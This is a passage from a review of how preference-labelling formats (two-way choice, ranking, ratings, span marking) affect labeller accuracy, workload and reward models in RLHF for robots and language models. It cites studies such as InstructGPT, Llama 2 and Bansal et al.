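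Adding mistakes to a simulated labeler makes it only partly realistic. A program that labels pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula makes more mistakes when the two rewards are close, but its error rate depends only on that gap. Confusing routes are no harder for it to judge than clear ones with the same rewards, and it is as accurate on the thousandth question as on the first. This is probably why the random delivery routes looked so good in simulation but not when people had to compare them.

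Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, give a robot a rough reward, which might come from an engineer or a language model, and use labellers' answers to learn a correction. They argue that people should find the robot's clips easier to judge because it heads towards its goal from the start. In their main experiments, on eight simulated tasks, the method learned faster than *PEBBLE*, but a program gave the answers from the true reward, so the results don't show whether people find the clips easier to judge. Metcalf's crowdworkers give some reason to doubt that they do, because their labels beat a program's in the first round, when the robot's movements were mostly random.

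A more realistic simulation would need data on how often people make mistakes in each format and how that changes over a session. Kompatscher's study gives error rates for two-way choice and group comparison, but its experts labelled for only 21 minutes per format, too short to show how error rates change after several hours.

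## What is known from labelling language model answers

The largest use of preference labels is in training language models, the programs behind chatbots. The labeller reads a prompt, which is a user's question or instruction, and judges two or more answers to it. Developers have collected millions of these judgements but have rarely tested one format against another. Their papers describe what labellers did and sometimes why. These descriptions can show that a format works on a large scale, but not that it is better than another, because successful models also differ in size, training data and method.

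### The reasons developers gave

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) paid labellers to pick the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with the labellers' picks 38% of the time in a sentiment task and 46% of the time for summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model. They say they did this to speed up collection, since ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, but they don't report how long a ranking took. Before ranking, labellers also had to score each answer from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They had already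 studied every answer by then, so the ranking itself may have added little work. The instructions encouraged ties between similar answers.

Pairs from one ranking were a poor substitute for newly collected ones. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data: it fit the training examples too closely to score new ones well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

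A year later, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) went back to two-way choice for Meta's chatbot, mainly to collect as wide a range of prompts as possible. Labellers wrote a prompt, read two answers, picked one and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better or only negligibly better. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. OpenAI's 33,000 training prompts could have produced up to 1.2 million pairs if every ranking had contained nine answers and no ties, but those pairs would have covered far fewer prompts.

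Both choices make sense if most of the work is reading. Nine answers contain 4.5 times as much text as two, and by the guarantee of Lee and colleagues, ranking nine options provides about as much information as 4.5 two-way choices, so the formats are about equally informative per answer read. With ranking, labellers read or write fewer prompts, but the reward model is also trained on fewer. Neither team mentions the labellers' comfort as a reason for its choice, and Meta's researchers left other formats to future work.

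The strength labels show how little a reward model can predict about close calls. On new comparisons for helpfulness, Meta's model agreed with the labeller 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible. The researchers also used the labels in training. If the labeller prefers A to B, the penalty becomes

−log(1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B − m))))

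where m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and 1, a margin of 1 raises the penalty from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margin made the reward model more accurate, especially on answers that clearly differed. It costs the labeller one more decision per question, and the paper doesn't report how hard people found that decision. In the slider studies by Wilde and colleagues, people found it harder to show the strength of a preference than simply to choose.

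Outsiders know much less about how companies label answers for their newest models. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls collecting preference data the most opaque part of modern training. Contracts with labelling companies often restrict what a developer can publish, and developers normally keep their instructions to labellers private. Very few open models come with both their human preference data and the method of collecting it, and Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. He says almost everyone trains on two-way choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Labelling screens still vary, however. Anthropic's early labellers used an eight-step scale with no tie, whereas the public website Chatbot Arena offered a tie button.

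### Six people judging summaries

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) came closer to an experiment in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, which compared two screens. The six trained annotators at Google had spent at least six months judging summaries and knew the existing screen well. They picked the best of five summaries on that screen, while on the new one they chose as many good summaries as they liked and ranked them. The new screen also let them click a word to highlight it wherever it appeared. They judged summaries of 500 documents on each screen, with three annotators per document.

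Average agreement on the best of five summaries fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46 when annotators had to rank the summaries as well as pick a favourite. A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If picks were spread evenly over the five summaries, two people chose the same one about 67% of the time without the ranking and 57% with it. The drop is surprising because the extra ranking shouldn't change which summary is best. The task with the ranking also took longer.

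Ranking may have distracted people from that choice, but the study can't show this because the screen and the task changed together, the documents came in two separate batches, and everyone had months of practice with only the old screen. Agreement over the last 100 judgements on the new screen was 0.52, so lack of practice probably explains part of the drop. Gooding and colleagues also attribute the drop to a higher mental load, but they didn't measure it.

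All the annotators wrote that the highlighting tool was useful, yet one of them had never highlighted a word. The researchers suspect that people felt they had to praise the new screen to protect their jobs. The same pressure could affect any survey in which an employer asks labellers how they like their work. Click records avoid this problem. They also revealed uncertainty, because how often annotators changed their top choice was significantly related to how well they agreed.

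Higher agreement does not necessarily produce a better reward model. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each. The model trained on a mixture of easy and contested pairs predicted new preferences best, ahead of the one trained on the pairs with the most agreement. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement did worst. Metcalf and colleagues got similar results with their simulated robot.

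The training pairs also affected which qualities the models picked up. Models trained on the mixed set matched expert scores best on coherence and coverage of important points. For faithfulness to the source, the correlation with expert scores was 0.35 with the mixed set and 0.75 with the high-agreement set. A format that raises agreement by showing people more obvious pairs could therefore improve one quality at the expense of another.

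### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and two-way choices lead to the same preferences. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose between two answers or called them equal. The researchers turned the ratings into preferences by comparing the two scores, and combined the judgements of three people for each answer or pair. These are the results for 500 pairs:

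| | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: answer 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: answer 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that about 60% of preferences depend on the format. In most of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners for only 14% of the pairs.

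Much of the disagreement may also come from the people doing the labelling. When the researchers compared one person's choices with the majority of three others using the same format, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point whenever only one side chose "equal". The table gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats when scored the same way, which is about the same. The format could still matter, because the comparison between formats combined three people's judgements on each side, which should have made them steadier and raised agreement. Testing this would require the same people to use both formats and repeat some questions in each.

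Some of the annotators' explanations suggest that the format changed what they looked for. In one example, people choosing between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring the answers separately marked the denser one down.

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label, with labels from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of people. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, and people judged the picks against an older model's answers. When the judges chose between the two answers, they preferred the pick 45.1% of the time if the reward model had learned from choices and 39.2% if it had learned from ratings. When the judges gave ratings instead, the model trained on ratings was ahead by less than a percentage point. The model trained on choices also had nearly twice as many labels, which makes its lead hard to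 interpret. Language models have no true reward to check the results against, so the format of the final test can influence which training format seems better.

### Long texts and false claims

Reading takes far longer than watching a two-second clip. The answers in Bansal's study averaged about 50 words, and each judgement probably took around half a minute, judging by the pay. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest person to 418 for the slowest. At those speeds, the study's 60 pairs would take about two to seven hours. The time records showed no sign that people had started rushing.

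When reading takes most of the labelling time, asking labellers for more detail adds little to it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) compares plain two-way choice with a format in which people also mark the passages they like and dislike. The plain choice took 419 seconds on average and the detailed format 455, or 9% more, though the study did not measure effort. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and the system recorded a preference for the new version. This gave 10.4 training pairs per question instead of one. The additional pairs depend on the model's rewriting, since nobody compared the new versions with the old ones.

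Labellers of language model answers also have to check factual claims. A robot clip contains everything the labeller needs to judge it, but a well-written answer can be false. InstructGPT's labellers had to watch for invented facts and also work out what an unknown user had meant. Llama 2's labellers knew what they wanted because they had written the prompt. Ranking probably makes this checking easier, since a labeller who has looked up the correct answer can use it to check all nine responses. With two-way choices about nine different prompts, the labeller might need nine searches.

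*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that makes long answers easier to compare by having a language model break each one into separate claims. The interface fades the less relevant claims and draws lines between related ones, and labellers can still open the full text (*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, 2026). In a test with 160 people, participants' judgements were on average 5% more accurate with the interface but took 18 seconds longer.

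Whether the interface is worthwhile depends on labellers' initial accuracy. If accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, each label would carry about 60% more information. The interface would then yield more information per minute of labelling whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than about half a minute, as comparisons of long answers do. The interface could also hide a problem that only shows in the full text, such as poor organisation.

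### Small studies of workload

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) contains the most direct comparison of formats, but also one of the least convincing. Its 15 professional annotators worked in three groups of five. One group made two-way choices, another used a five-point scale, and the third used the researchers' own format, based on a branch of mathematics that represents hesitation separately from support and opposition.

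Labelling took 38.1 seconds per example with the new format, 45.2 with two-way choice and 52.8 with the five-point scale. The paper also reports that quality fell less during long sessions with the new format. The new format's speed advantage over two-way choice is odd, because it is designed to record more about a preference. Each group had five people, so one annotator in the two-way choice group who took 36 seconds longer per example than the others could account for the whole gap between those two formats.

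*onPanda* (2026) describes a tool already in use for producing training data, in which people correct a model's answer word by word instead of comparing answers. Three annotators rated their workload from 0 to 10 with an adapted NASA-TLX, giving the tool 3.1 and two existing tools 5.4 and 6.8. One annotator found ranking mentally taxing because it meant keeping a very long text in mind. That complaint is plausible, but three people are too few to give reliable scores, and the researchers were testing their own product. The scores for the two existing tools also differed by 1.4 points, so screen design may matter as well as format.

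In *CQA-Eval* (2025), annotators judged long medical answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence. One annotator preferred the sentence-level format, although it was more mentally demanding, because it allowed a more thorough judgement. Another found single sentences tricky because they still had to be read in context. As in the job study, the easier format was not always preferred.

None of these studies compares the workload of two-way choice with that of ranking several answers, which is where InstructGPT and Llama 2 differed.

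### Paid work and distressing text

Most of the user studies in robotics lasted less than an hour, whereas language model labellers may do this work for months. How companies pay them can matter as much as the format. Google's annotators earned a daily rate regardless of how many summaries they judged, so they had no reason to hurry. If a company pays the same for each ranking as for each two-way choice, labellers earn less for the same effort when they rank.

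The InstructGPT team surveyed its labellers, and 19 of the roughly 40 replied. Eighteen found the work enjoyable, 17 thought the pay was fair, and all 19 were glad they had done it. Six found it repetitive. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to please, but those who disliked the job may not have replied or may already have left. The survey had no questions about stress or tiredness. Everyone did the same kind of labelling, so the replies can't show whether people would have been just as happy with two-way choices as with ranking.

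Some of the stress comes from the texts. Ouyang and colleagues selected labellers partly for their ability to recognise toxic, sexual or violent material, and labellers marked about 7% of the training prompts for the reward model as sensitive. Meta gave its safety labellers instructions for writing prompts meant to provoke bad answers. In 53% of the safety comparisons that Touvron and colleagues kept, at least one answer was unsafe, and in 35% both were. An unsafe answer isn't always upsetting, since it may only be bad medical advice, but a labeller has to read a description of violence to judge it, whether by rating, choosing or ranking. Choosing between two answers at a time spreads such texts out more than ranking nine answers to the same violent prompt, but labellers still have to read them. Shorter shifts and letting labellers skip prompts would probably help more than a different format.
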